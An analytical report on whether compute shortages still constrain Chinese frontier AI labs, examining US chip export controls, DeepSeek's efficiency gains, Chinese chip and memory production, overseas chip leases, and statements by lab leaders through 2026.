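# Evidence that compute shortages still constrain Chinese frontier AI labs after 2025

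## What is the claim that efficiency defeated chip controls, and what would count against it?

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 to slow Chinese progress in AI and chipmaking. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese lab owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and seemed to have cost very little to build. A week later Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, lost more than $600 billion of its market value in a day. Many people concluded that Chinese engineers had learned to do without the chips, so the controls had failed.

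### Training, inference and accelerators

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is the computation that sets their values. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model learns to predict text using a broad range of data. Later stages teach it to follow instructions or work through problems in steps, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and is rewarded for good ones. Inference is running the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks.

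Training and inference both use compute, or computing power. A training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and then ends. Inference continues for as long as people use the model, and its compute use grows with the number of users and the length of the model's reasoning. Research also needs compute, because a lab tests many designs at small scale before it commits to a large run.

An accelerator is a chip built for these calculations, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend series. Its usefulness depends on how fast it calculates, its memory, and how quickly it exchanges data with the chips around it. The best accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast, stacked kind. Much of the history of the controls depends on which of these properties the rules covered.

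### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first broad rule in October 2022. It restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of the link to other chips, which ruled out Nvidia's A100 and H100. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records that Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing power but cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second. US officials had expected Nvidia to need years to design a version for China. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, Nvidia made the A800 by blowing fuses on finished A100s, and the H800 needed only minor re-engineering. Officials understood the mistake by December 2022 but did not correct it until October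 2023. In the meantime, Chinese companies legally bought large numbers of chips that were nearly as good as the banned ones.

The October 2023 rule stopped exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips to China. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates far more slowly than an H100 but has fast memory, so it suits inference better than training. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and to more chipmaking tools.

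US policy on chip exports changed repeatedly in 2025. A January rule would have set up worldwide licensing for AI chips, partly to stop Chinese companies from getting them through other countries, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May. In April the administration required a licence for Nvidia's H20, which effectively halted sales to China. By August it was granting those licences in exchange for 15% of the proceeds. By then the Chinese government also had objections. Its internet regulator raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip made for China.

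A larger reversal followed in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, until then the best chip China could legally buy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the US government would take 25% of the revenue, which it collects as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States for testing. The rule allowing these sales, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review and capped shipments of each chip to China at half the number shipped to American customers.

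US approval to sell chips to China did not lead to many deliveries. In late February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had yet to sell one H200 there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The department had cleared about ten Chinese firms by May, but on 14 July another official described exports so far as "minimal", as reported in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, received their first deliveries, which required import licences from Beijing. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that the US allowed each company about 100,000 chips and that most of them had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed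 chips of this generation to China in the third quarter but had stopped shipping them by mid-November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Since 19 November 2026 another rule has required licences for large overseas rentals of US chips to Chinese companies.

### The efficiency claim at its strongest

The case starts with V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each piece of text, so each step takes a small fraction of the computation that its full size suggests. DeepSeek's engineers also did much of the arithmetic at low precision and arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts training at 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. It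 reports performance comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

R1 added little to that. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 512 H800s running for about 198 hours to train a first version and about 80 hours to train the final one, plus 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data. The total is roughly 147,000 chip-hours, or under $300,000 at the same rental rate. *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't* (Ball, 2025) called R1 the first model to publicly match o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model.

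Within days of R1's release, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that "scarcity fosters innovation." It said American engineers with plentiful chips feel little pressure to use them well, while Chinese engineers have no choice, so the controls may be speeding China up. Angela Zhang, a law professor whom CSIS quotes, called the efficiency gains a direct response to the restrictions. In October 2025, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) extended the argument to the wider Chinese industry, crediting scarcity with several new training and memory-saving methods and with the rise of Chinese accelerators. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* was still making a version of the argument a year after R1.

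The strongest version of the claim is that the compute needed for any fixed level of performance keeps falling, so a lab with few chips will reach that level a little later regardless of US policy. This argument does not depend on DeepSeek having beaten any competitor. Scarcity also pushes such a lab to find efficiency gains sooner. Once China makes good accelerators of its own, as Brookings expects, its labs will have both the chips and the habit of using them efficiently. On this view, the controls cause a short delay but make China a stronger competitor.

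Good evidence supports the part of the claim about motives. Several of V3's methods make most sense as ways around a slow link between chips, the handicap that Nvidia built into the H800. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a committee of Congress that efficiency is far more central to research in Chinese labs than in American ones, "largely out of necessity". But this evidence also counts against the claim that efficiency defeated the controls, because if engineers redesigned their training around a shortage, the shortage was affecting them.

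### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek gave $5.6 million as the cost of training V3, not of building a frontier lab. The V3 report explicitly excludes earlier research and trial runs of the architecture, algorithms and data from that figure. CSIS describes it as the cost of the final pretraining run alone. That is slightly off, since the total includes 5,000 chip-hours of later training, but CSIS is right that the figure omits the hundreds of experiments that made the final run possible and all the compute for serving users.

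An hourly rental price also leaves out the cost of owning the machines. CSIS cites an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and High-Flyer held about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous sources, and some of those machines presumably served other purposes, so its estimate is a poor measure of V3's cost, as $5.6 million is of the lab's. If the estimate is even roughly right, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 were about 4% of the total.

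The type of chip matters as much as the number. High-Flyer bought some 10,000 A100s before the controls began, and the rules allowed exports of H800s to China until October 2023. V3 therefore shows what a very good team could do with nearly first-rate chips under a badly drawn rule. It is weak evidence about what a lab can do with only the chips that later rules allow. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) made this point, noting that an H100 has 6.7 times the processing power of an H20 and that controls need time to take effect. The point about timing can become an excuse, because supporters of the controls can always say that the real effects lie ahead, but by late 2026 enough time has passed to check.

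### Why efficiency multiplies compute

A constraint is binding when loosening it would change the result. If a lab's researchers have ideas for fifty experiments a month but chips for only twenty, compute is a binding constraint because more chips would mean more experiments. If the same lab had chips for eighty, compute would no longer be binding, since some chips would sit idle and the lab would do better to hire more researchers. A lab can still do excellent work under a binding constraint. Compute can also be binding for one activity and not another, as when a company has enough chips to train a model but too few to serve everyone who wants to use it.

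Efficiency changes how much a lab gets from each chip. To a first approximation,

effective compute = number of chips × efficiency.

Suppose an American lab has 100,000 chips and a Chinese lab has 10,000 but uses them twice as efficiently. The Chinese lab's effective compute is then equal to 20,000 of the American lab's chips, or a fifth of its rival's total. If the Chinese lab publishes its methods, as DeepSeek did in great detail, and the American lab adopts them, the American lab's effective compute doubles and the gap returns to tenfold. To match its rival through efficiency alone, the Chinese lab would have to become ten times as efficient and keep its methods secret.

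*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), published more than a year before R1, describes two effects of efficiency gains. The "access effect" lets more actors reach a given level of performance. The "performance effect" lets every actor get more from its budget, including the one with the largest. Public discussion of R1 focused on the access effect and mostly overlooked the performance effect. Yet methods visibly spread between labs. Hugging Face quotes Jerry Tworek, then a research lead at OpenAI, as saying that a reinforcement learning method from DeepSeek had accelerated the work of most US labs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 made the controls more important. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and had called for tighter controls before R1 appeared, but readers can check his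 reasoning without trusting his motives.

DeepSeek's efficiency gains were also closer to the existing trend than they looked. RAND estimates that, over the long run, the compute needed for a given result has halved about every eight months. Over twelve years, that is eighteen halvings, or a factor of about 262,000, and American labs kept buying more chips throughout. RAND also argues that if scarcity drove innovation, startups with little compute would lead the field. That argument refutes only a crude version of the claim, because scarcity can steer researchers towards methods that need less compute without making them better researchers overall.

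The multiplication is a simplification. Some methods help only on handicapped chips, and American labs had already found others and kept quiet about them. Ideas and answers also reach China from elsewhere, partly through distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's output. A more serious problem is working out how far a fivefold shortfall sets a lab back in practice. CSIS cites estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that algorithms improve about 3-fold a year and computing resources grow about 4.6-fold, or 13.8-fold together. If both labs advance at that pace, the one with a fifth of the effective compute reaches any given level about seven months after its rival (log 5 ÷ log 13.8 ≈ 0.61 of a year). A tenfold shortfall means a delay of between ten and eleven months. This arithmetic is rough, but it suggests that a large chip shortage would produce a delay of about half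 a year, so a delay of that size between American and Chinese models does not show that chips have stopped mattering.

Someone who holds the efficiency claim can accept all of this and still reasonably say that half a year is too little to justify the controls. This is different from saying that the controls have no effect.

### Three claims that people run together

"China is short of compute because of export controls" contains three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

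*Chips are scarce.* Chinese labs want more accelerators at roughly the normal price than they can get. Purchase records, rental prices and estimates of the national stock help test this claim.

*Scarcity slows the labs.* With more chips they would build better models, build them sooner or serve more people. But a chip shortage can make little difference to a lab if something else, such as data or experienced staff, holds it back more.

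*US controls cause the scarcity.* This claim is the hardest of the three to establish, because the scarcity has at least two other causes, limited capital and Chinese policy. Chan attributes the compute shortage at Chinese labs to limited capital as well as the controls, and contrasts Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. When Chinese regulators warn companies against buying the H20, or let in H200s one licence at a time, the resulting shortage is partly China's own choice. US controls still account for a large share of the scarcity. They keep Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips out altogether, and the restrictions on HBM and chipmaking tools limit how many accelerators Chinese factories can produce in their place. Chan expects those restrictions to speed up Chinese chipmaking in the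 longer run, so the controls could eventually help to end the scarcity.

Even if Beijing blocked a shipment, critics of the controls therefore can't infer that the labs had no use for it. Defenders of the controls also can't assume that Washington caused the whole shortage if a lab is desperate for chips.

### What each side should expect to see

If compute is a binding constraint on Chinese labs, what they say, buy, build and sell should look different than if efficiency had made up for the missing chips.

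| Evidence | If compute is a binding constraint | If efficiency has made up for the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Statements by lab leaders | They keep naming compute as a main limit, even where the admission hurts them | They name data, talent or demand, and complaints about chips fade after early 2025 |
| Purchases | Labs pay high prices, rent abroad and take legal risks to get US chips | Labs make do with what is cheap and nearby, and pass up better chips that both governments allow |
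| Training problems | Labs resort to Chinese chips before these are ready, and lose time | Labs move between kinds of chip at little cost |
| Release dates | Models come late, and chip supply accounts for the delay | Delays are no more common than in US labs, and have other causes |
| Rationing | Quotas, queues and price rises appear when demand jumps, and ease when chips arrive | Labs meet new demand at low and stable prices |
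| Capability lag | The lag persists, or widens as US companies add chips faster | The lag shrinks towards zero while the gap in chips grows |

These tests differ in strength. Founders' statements are weak evidence, because a founder who blames chips may be excusing a weak model or asking the government for help. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that the company's problem was chip bans, not money. His statement is somewhat more credible because DeepSeek was doing well and was not seeking investment at the time. Purchases are harder to fake, since companies don't pay a premium for chips they don't need. Training problems are evidence against the idea that any chip is good enough, but they may reflect immature software that a year of work will fix. The best-known case is DeepSeek's reported failure to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips.

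Rationing at a Chinese lab is much weaker evidence that chip controls are constraining it if American labs ration to the same extent. In early 2025 DeepSeek stopped accepting new users and blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a lack of capacity was far more likely. At about the same time, OpenAI limited the use of its GPT-4.5 model because it had run out of chips, although no export rule applies to OpenAI. Chinese labs' lag is the most important measure but also the most ambiguous, since shortages of money, data or talent could cause the same delay.

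The best evidence would come from changes in chip supply. If a lab receives a large batch of H200s and soon afterwards lifts its quotas or releases a model it had held back, a lack of chips was constraining it. If nothing changes, chips were not the constraint. To identify the cause of a shortage, one would also have to know which chips the lab tried to get and whether an American rule, a Chinese regulator or the price prevented it from getting them.

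## How much computing power do Chinese labs have, and how do they get it?

Chinese companies have far less compute than American ones. They buy accelerators from Huawei and other Chinese designers, import the Nvidia chips that both governments permit, buy up Nvidia cards meant for workstations and games, and rent the best chips in data centres abroad. Smugglers also bring in some chips. Chinese chip output grew quickly in 2026, but according to figures reported that October, demand exceeded it by about 1.5 million chips.

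### The size of the gap

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a September study from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, put the American share of the world's deployed computing power at more than 70%. Even if China owned all the rest, the United States would have at least 2.3 times as much as China. But China shares the rest with Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and other countries, and if it holds half, the ratio is almost five to one. These ratios are rough because the 70% is a round number. The figure also presumably counts chips by owner, so hardware that a Chinese company rents from an American one would count as American.

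A finer comparison counts chips and converts them to H100-equivalents. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), an Epoch AI study, lists each chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which labs commonly use for training. An H100 reaches 989 trillion operations a second. Huawei's Ascend 910B reaches 376 trillion and the newer 910C reaches 752 trillion, so they count as 0.38 and 0.76 of an H100. Nvidia's B300, which US rules keep out of China, reaches about 2,500 trillion and counts as 2.5 H100s. By RAND's comparison, an H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100.

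| Supply | Chips | H100-equivalents on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips legally delivered to China, 2024 | about 1 million | 150,000 if all were H20s, more if some were H800s |
| Huawei output, 2024 | 200,000 to 507,000 | 76,000 to 190,000 |
| Huawei output, 2025 | 805,000 | 550,000 |
| Output of all Chinese brands, 2026 | 3.5 million | 1.3 to 2.7 million |
| H200s that Washington allowed ByteDance and Tencent, 2026 | about 200,000 | about 200,000 |
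| Tencent's reported lease from Oracle | 100,000 | up to 250,000 |

These numbers vary widely in quality. Blablová and Rahman took the Nvidia figure and the lower Huawei figure for 2024 from published estimates. The higher Huawei figure for 2024 and the figure for 2025 come from Patel and colleagues, who track the supply of Huawei's parts. Both groups are careful, and they wrote within two months of each other after 2024 had ended, but their Huawei figures for that year differ by a factor of 2.5. The 2026 total and the Tencent lease come from Moneycontrol, an Indian news site. The range for 2026 assumes that the average Chinese chip fell between a 910B and a 910C, and the top figure for Tencent assumes that Oracle supplies B300s.

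The rows add up to between two and four million H100-equivalents over three years. Most of that is from 2026 and depends on the least reliable figure in the table. The total excludes chips bought before 2024 and includes some that had not yet arrived.

Specifications also overstate the usefulness of some chips and understate that of others. The 910C's specifications suggest 76% of an H100's performance, but it reached about 60% in DeepSeek's tests. The H20 is more useful for inference than its rating of 0.15 H100s suggests.

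Blablová and Rahman calculate that the 400,000 Ascend chips Huawei was reportedly aiming to make in 2025 could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year. That is enough for about a thousand training runs like that of DeepSeek's V3, which took at most 10²⁵ operations. China clearly has enough compute to train a good model, but dozens of developers share the chips, much of the capacity goes to inference, and frontier labs now want runs far larger than V3's.

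### What limits Chinese chipmaking

An accelerator consists mainly of one or more silicon dies, which do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them, which hold the data. One factory prints many dies on a wafer, cuts them out and tests them. Another joins the working dies to the HBM in a step called packaging, so whichever part is scarcest limits how many accelerators can be made.

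Huawei designs the Ascend dies and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, manufactures them. The most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, come almost exclusively from the Dutch company ASML. Export controls prevent SMIC from getting them, so it has to use older machines near the limit of their capabilities. Blablová and Rahman put SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work, below 50%, compared with 90% at its Taiwanese rival TSMC for the same process generation. SMIC therefore gets barely half as many usable dies per wafer. This makes each chip more expensive, but China can still get the chips if the state covers the extra cost.

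Much of Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 didn't depend on SMIC. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of the controls. Blablová and Rahman report that over two million went to shell companies. Each 910C uses two of these dies, and Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out by about mid-2026.

By then they expected SMIC could take over. They estimated its capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calculated that a single-digit percentage of it would yield more than a million Ascend dies. Huawei was also building its own factories. The controls on chipmaking tools had gaps, because Japan and the Netherlands often matched American rules six months late or not at all, and Chinese buyers stockpiled tools during the delays. On this account, the controls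 made Chinese dies more expensive and delayed them, but would no longer limit how many chips Huawei could finish.

### The memory bottleneck

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and connected vertically through the silicon. Chinese factories made very little of it in 2025, and almost all of China's supply came from abroad, mainly from Samsung.

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped seven million HBM stacks to China in that month, and that earlier deliveries and other suppliers brought China's total to about 13 million. Each Huawei 910C chip needs eight stacks, so that is enough for 1.6 million chips. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up the foreign stock by the end of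 2025.

After that, Huawei would depend on CXMT, China's main memory maker. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to produce about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could have made more than five million with unlimited memory. They therefore predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than the 805,000 it made in 2025, and wrote that China had no domestic accelerator industry without foreign HBM.

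The Chinese government's conduct in trade talks in 2025 gives some support for this. According to the same study, it asked Washington to relax the restrictions on HBM, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. A government can ask for only so much in a negotiation, so China presumably asked for what it needed most. This is better evidence than a complaint in the press, although SemiAnalysis strongly favours tighter controls and is reporting the talks second-hand.

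### What the October 2026 figures show

The prediction that output would fall looks wrong, at least for the industry as a whole. Moneycontrol reported in October 2026 that Chinese output had more than doubled that year and would reach 3.5 million chips, against demand of over five million. The source seems to be the Financial Times, which Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* (2026) credits with reporting that output had doubled but still fell short of demand. Tom's Hardware says the report drew on industry insiders, so the figures are best read as what people in the trade believed. Moneycontrol also gives 2023 as the year demand would pass ten million chips, which must be an error for a later year, most likely 2027.

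The 3.5 million figure counts chips that Chinese companies designed, including about a million made in foreign factories. If the figure is accurate, China's own factories produced around 2.5 million. The total also combines Huawei's best accelerators with weaker chips from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others.

That mixture may explain how output could double despite the memory shortage. Some designs use slower and more plentiful kinds of memory, which Patel and colleagues consider unsuitable for leading language models. CXMT may also have made more HBM than they expected, or more foreign stacks may have entered China. The published totals do not show which of these happened. If CXMT solved the problem, the main bottleneck is going away, but many more chips with slow memory would help Chinese companies serve small models and do much less for a frontier lab.

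The demand figure is even less certain, because the number of chips companies want depends on their price and quality. A company that can't get one B300 needs more than three 910Cs to match its rated speed, so weaker chips raise the number that companies say they need. Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards also fill part of the gap. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese technology companies bought more than a million of them. The 1.5 million chip shortfall therefore overstates how many orders went entirely unmet, but it probably understates how far Chinese companies were from the compute they wanted.

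### Nvidia chips, and Beijing's limits on buying them

Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the share at 50% in May 2025 and has since said that Nvidia's share of the data-centre market there has effectively vanished. American rules account for much of that fall, but Beijing also contributed. It limits H200 imports and urges companies to use Chinese chips, and Moneycontrol reports that its regulators now question whether companies need the workstation cards they have ordered.

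Beijing is accepting less compute now, despite the shortage, so that Huawei gets more customers. Programmers have spent more than fifteen years building on CUDA, the software that runs Nvidia's chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2019, and developers complain of crashes and thin documentation. Such software improves when many demanding customers use it, and they won't use CANN if they can have Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek and Z.ai are reportedly building data centres with large numbers of Huawei chips, as Beijing intends.

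Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more workstation cards than Nvidia expects to make. These graphics processors for high-powered desktop computers are slow enough to fall under the American limits, so Nvidia needs no licence to sell them in China. *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026) relays a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a new card, the RTX Pro 5500, at about $11,400 each, or around $35 billion in total. The card was not due to ship commercially until early 2027. Orders from all Chinese companies exceeded six million, but Nvidia expected to make at most three million for the whole world in 2027 and told some customers that they would get 5% to 10% of what they had asked for. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* (2026) reported that the share Nvidia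 could deliver had fallen to about 1%. The $70 billion probably refers to the same orders, since six million cards at $11,400 each come to $68 billion.

Orders of this kind exaggerate demand. A buyer who expects to receive a tenth of an order has good reason to ask for ten times what it needs, and placing an order that Nvidia cannot fill costs little. Firm contracts are a better guide. For example, Tansun Technology, a company listed in Shenzhen, disclosed on 13 October that it would buy 20,000 of the cards, and warned its shareholders that deliveries might come late or fall short.

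Price evidence is harder to exaggerate. In mid-2025 Nvidia launched a similar card, the RTX 6000D, and Chinese companies mostly turned it down as too expensive for its performance. Nvidia has since discontinued it, and Kwon reports that its price in China had doubled a year later. Some of the early reluctance may have been political, since Beijing was then discouraging purchases of Nvidia's China-specific chips, and a discontinued product gets scarcer whatever the demand. Still, the price increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that efficiency had made up for the missing chips.

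The buyers want the RTX Pro 5500 mainly for inference, so these orders show that China's internet giants lack the capacity to serve users. They are much weaker evidence about whether a lab such as DeepSeek or Moonshot can train its next model. Nvidia can't fill the orders because it is short of manufacturing capacity at TSMC, not because an American official stopped it. It expects to use much of the capacity it has for Rubin, its next data-centre platform, so a customer in Germany would have trouble getting the card too. But Chinese companies are queuing for millions of desktop cards only because export controls stop them from buying B300s. Nvidia itself blamed "outdated" curbs, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, though it has a commercial interest in selling the better chips.

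### Renting abroad, and smuggling

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent a B300 that somebody else owned and kept outside China, but it could not buy one for a subsidiary in Malaysia without a licence. Since November 2023, the licence requirement has covered companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. The Commerce Department confirmed this in May 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

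Tencent has agreed to lease 100,000 processors in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle, according to the news site Moneycontrol, and ByteDance and Alibaba are pursuing similar deals. The data centres hold recent Nvidia chips such as the B300. If all of Tencent's are B300s, the lease provides as much computing power as about 330,000 Ascend 910Cs, or half of all the 910Cs that Huawei made in 2025. The terms are not public, so 100,000 may be a ceiling that Tencent reaches over several years, though even a fraction of that number would be significant.

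Renting also has drawbacks that a company with enough chips at home would avoid. Data has to travel further, the provider is subject to American law, and the US government can end the arrangement by changing a rule, as it has now threatened to do. Tencent apparently accepted these drawbacks to get the chips. American labs also rent a great deal of compute, so a lease alone isn't evidence that export controls are constraining Chinese labs. However, Chinese companies are renting chips abroad that they aren't allowed to import.

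Blablová and Rahman think it likely that tens of thousands of high-end Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024, while roughly a million arrived legally. Most of the legal chips were deliberately weak, so chip counts understate how much computing power smuggling added. Thirty thousand smuggled H100s would have about the same raw processing power as 200,000 H20s. Smuggling could therefore have mattered to a few labs that wanted good training chips, even if it hardly changed the national total. The estimate is rough, like any estimate of illegal trade, and it predates both the H200 licences and the large overseas leases, which gave big companies a legal alternative.

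### The remote-access rule

The United States acted against the leases on 19 November 2026. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses "super intelligence" throughout where other documents use "artificial intelligence".

The supplier must get the licence, not the Chinese customer. Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a country, needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will provide "significant" compute to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This applies wherever the data centre is, even if the access is indirect. If a data centre takes on such a customer after it has the chips, its owner or operator needs the licence. Officials decide each application on its merits, so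 the rule is not an outright ban on leasing compute to these companies.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. For an H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s, or at most about 300 B300s. The lease reported for Tencent would be more than 100 times the threshold.

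The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of centres networked to work as one. A company could apparently rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected centres without anyone needing a licence. That scattered capacity would be fairly good for serving users and running small experiments, but useless for one large training run. A single site under the limit could still have held the 512 H800s that DeepSeek used to turn V3 into R1, though the cluster that trained V3 would have been well over it.

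Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or "face future export restrictions". The text does not require them to switch off the chips. A provider that already has all the chips it needs might ignore the threat, but one that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation can hardly do so.

Commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product to show someone, are exempt. This exemption could be wide, because TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has as strong a claim as any company to need chips for recommendations, and the same chips can train a language model. To tell whether the exemption applies, the operator would have to know what its tenant is running.

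The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and certain reports are filed. The department sees a high risk that chips sent to these countries will end up with Chinese users. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a Singapore data-centre company suspected of selling remote access to Chinese firms. As an American company, Oracle would be exempt from the country requirement but not from the one on remote access.

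The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad. Foreign factories must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI accelerator unless they can show otherwise, and the rule removes some of the ways to show this when the designer is based in a country like China. If this works as intended, it could block some of the million foreign-made chips counted in the 2026 total.

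By early December the rule had been in force for barely two weeks. The department is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may change the threshold or the way it adds up linked sites. Until it grants or refuses some large licences, nobody can say how much rented compute Chinese labs will lose.

### Can Chinese output close the gap in 2027?

The most serious counterargument is that the shortage is temporary. Chinese chip output doubled in one year despite controls meant to prevent that, and forecasters had expected it to fall. The chips are also improving. Blablová and Rahman find that Western chips were about ten times as fast as Chinese ones in 2018 but only three times as fast in 2025. Alibaba promotes its new processor, the Zhenwu V900, as the most advanced in China, and Huawei plans to release a training chip, the Ascend 960DT, early in 2027.

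If output doubled again, it would reach seven million chips in 2027, still short of the ten million that Moneycontrol gives for demand, assuming that figure is for 2027. SMIC's advanced capacity was due to grow by a third between 2026 and 2027, from 60,000 to 80,000 wafers a month, so the rest of the increase would have to come from better yields, from Huawei's own factories, from wafers now used for phone chips, or from abroad.

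Memory is the largest source of uncertainty in the forecasts, which could prove too high or too low. CXMT already processes around 250,000 wafers a month, nearly all for ordinary memory. Patel and colleagues think that converting less than half of that capacity to HBM could produce tens of millions of stacks a year, and each 910C needs eight. The dies to go with them should be available, so Chinese output of good accelerators could jump within a year or so if the conversion succeeds. If CXMT can't get the tools or struggles with yields, China may keep making large numbers of chips that are poorly suited to frontier work. Patel and colleagues expected the conversion to happen eventually and argued that well-targeted controls on tools would slow it.

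At recent growth rates, Chinese chips would take about ten years to match Nvidia's in memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of memory. Blablová and Rahman suggest that Chinese chips could reach parity as soon as the next generation, but their own figures don't support this. Bandwidth has grown by 24% a year for Chinese chips and 13% for others, and Nvidia's B200 has 2.5 times the bandwidth of the 910C. In their broader and more cautious forecast, they expect China to stay at least one generation behind in hardware and at a substantial disadvantage in scaling AI for the rest of the decade.

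That forecast dates from July 2025, and outsiders have since underestimated Chinese output at least once, so it deserves somewhat less weight. But to close the gap, China has to add compute faster than American companies do, and they are spending several times as much, on chips that each provide about as much compute as three of Huawei's. Chinese labs will very likely have more compute at the end of 2027 than they have now. Whether their share of the world's compute grows depends mostly on CXMT's memory production and on what the US government does about the overseas leases.

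## What do the heads of Chinese labs say is holding them back?

Leaders of several Chinese labs said in 2026 that they were short of compute. Some also named limits that more chips would not remove, such as a reluctance to take risks and the slow work of preparing training data. The most detailed account is a leaked transcript of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his investors. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript.

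### Public statements from January to July 2026

Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder and chief scientist, spoke at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Z.ai held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. He warned that China's success with open models, which anyone can download, had made people overconfident. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he said the gap with the United States "might still be widening" because American companies keep most of their large models closed. He was talking more about hidden models than about chips. Later that day he doubted that computation alone would bring good returns, since a lab could spend one or two billion on scaling up and gain very little.

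Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, blamed compute more directly. He said the US may have 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. He added that OpenAI and its rivals put a huge amount of theirs into research on the next generation, while Qwen used the vast majority of its compute just to meet its delivery commitments. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in three to five years at 20%, which he called very optimistic.

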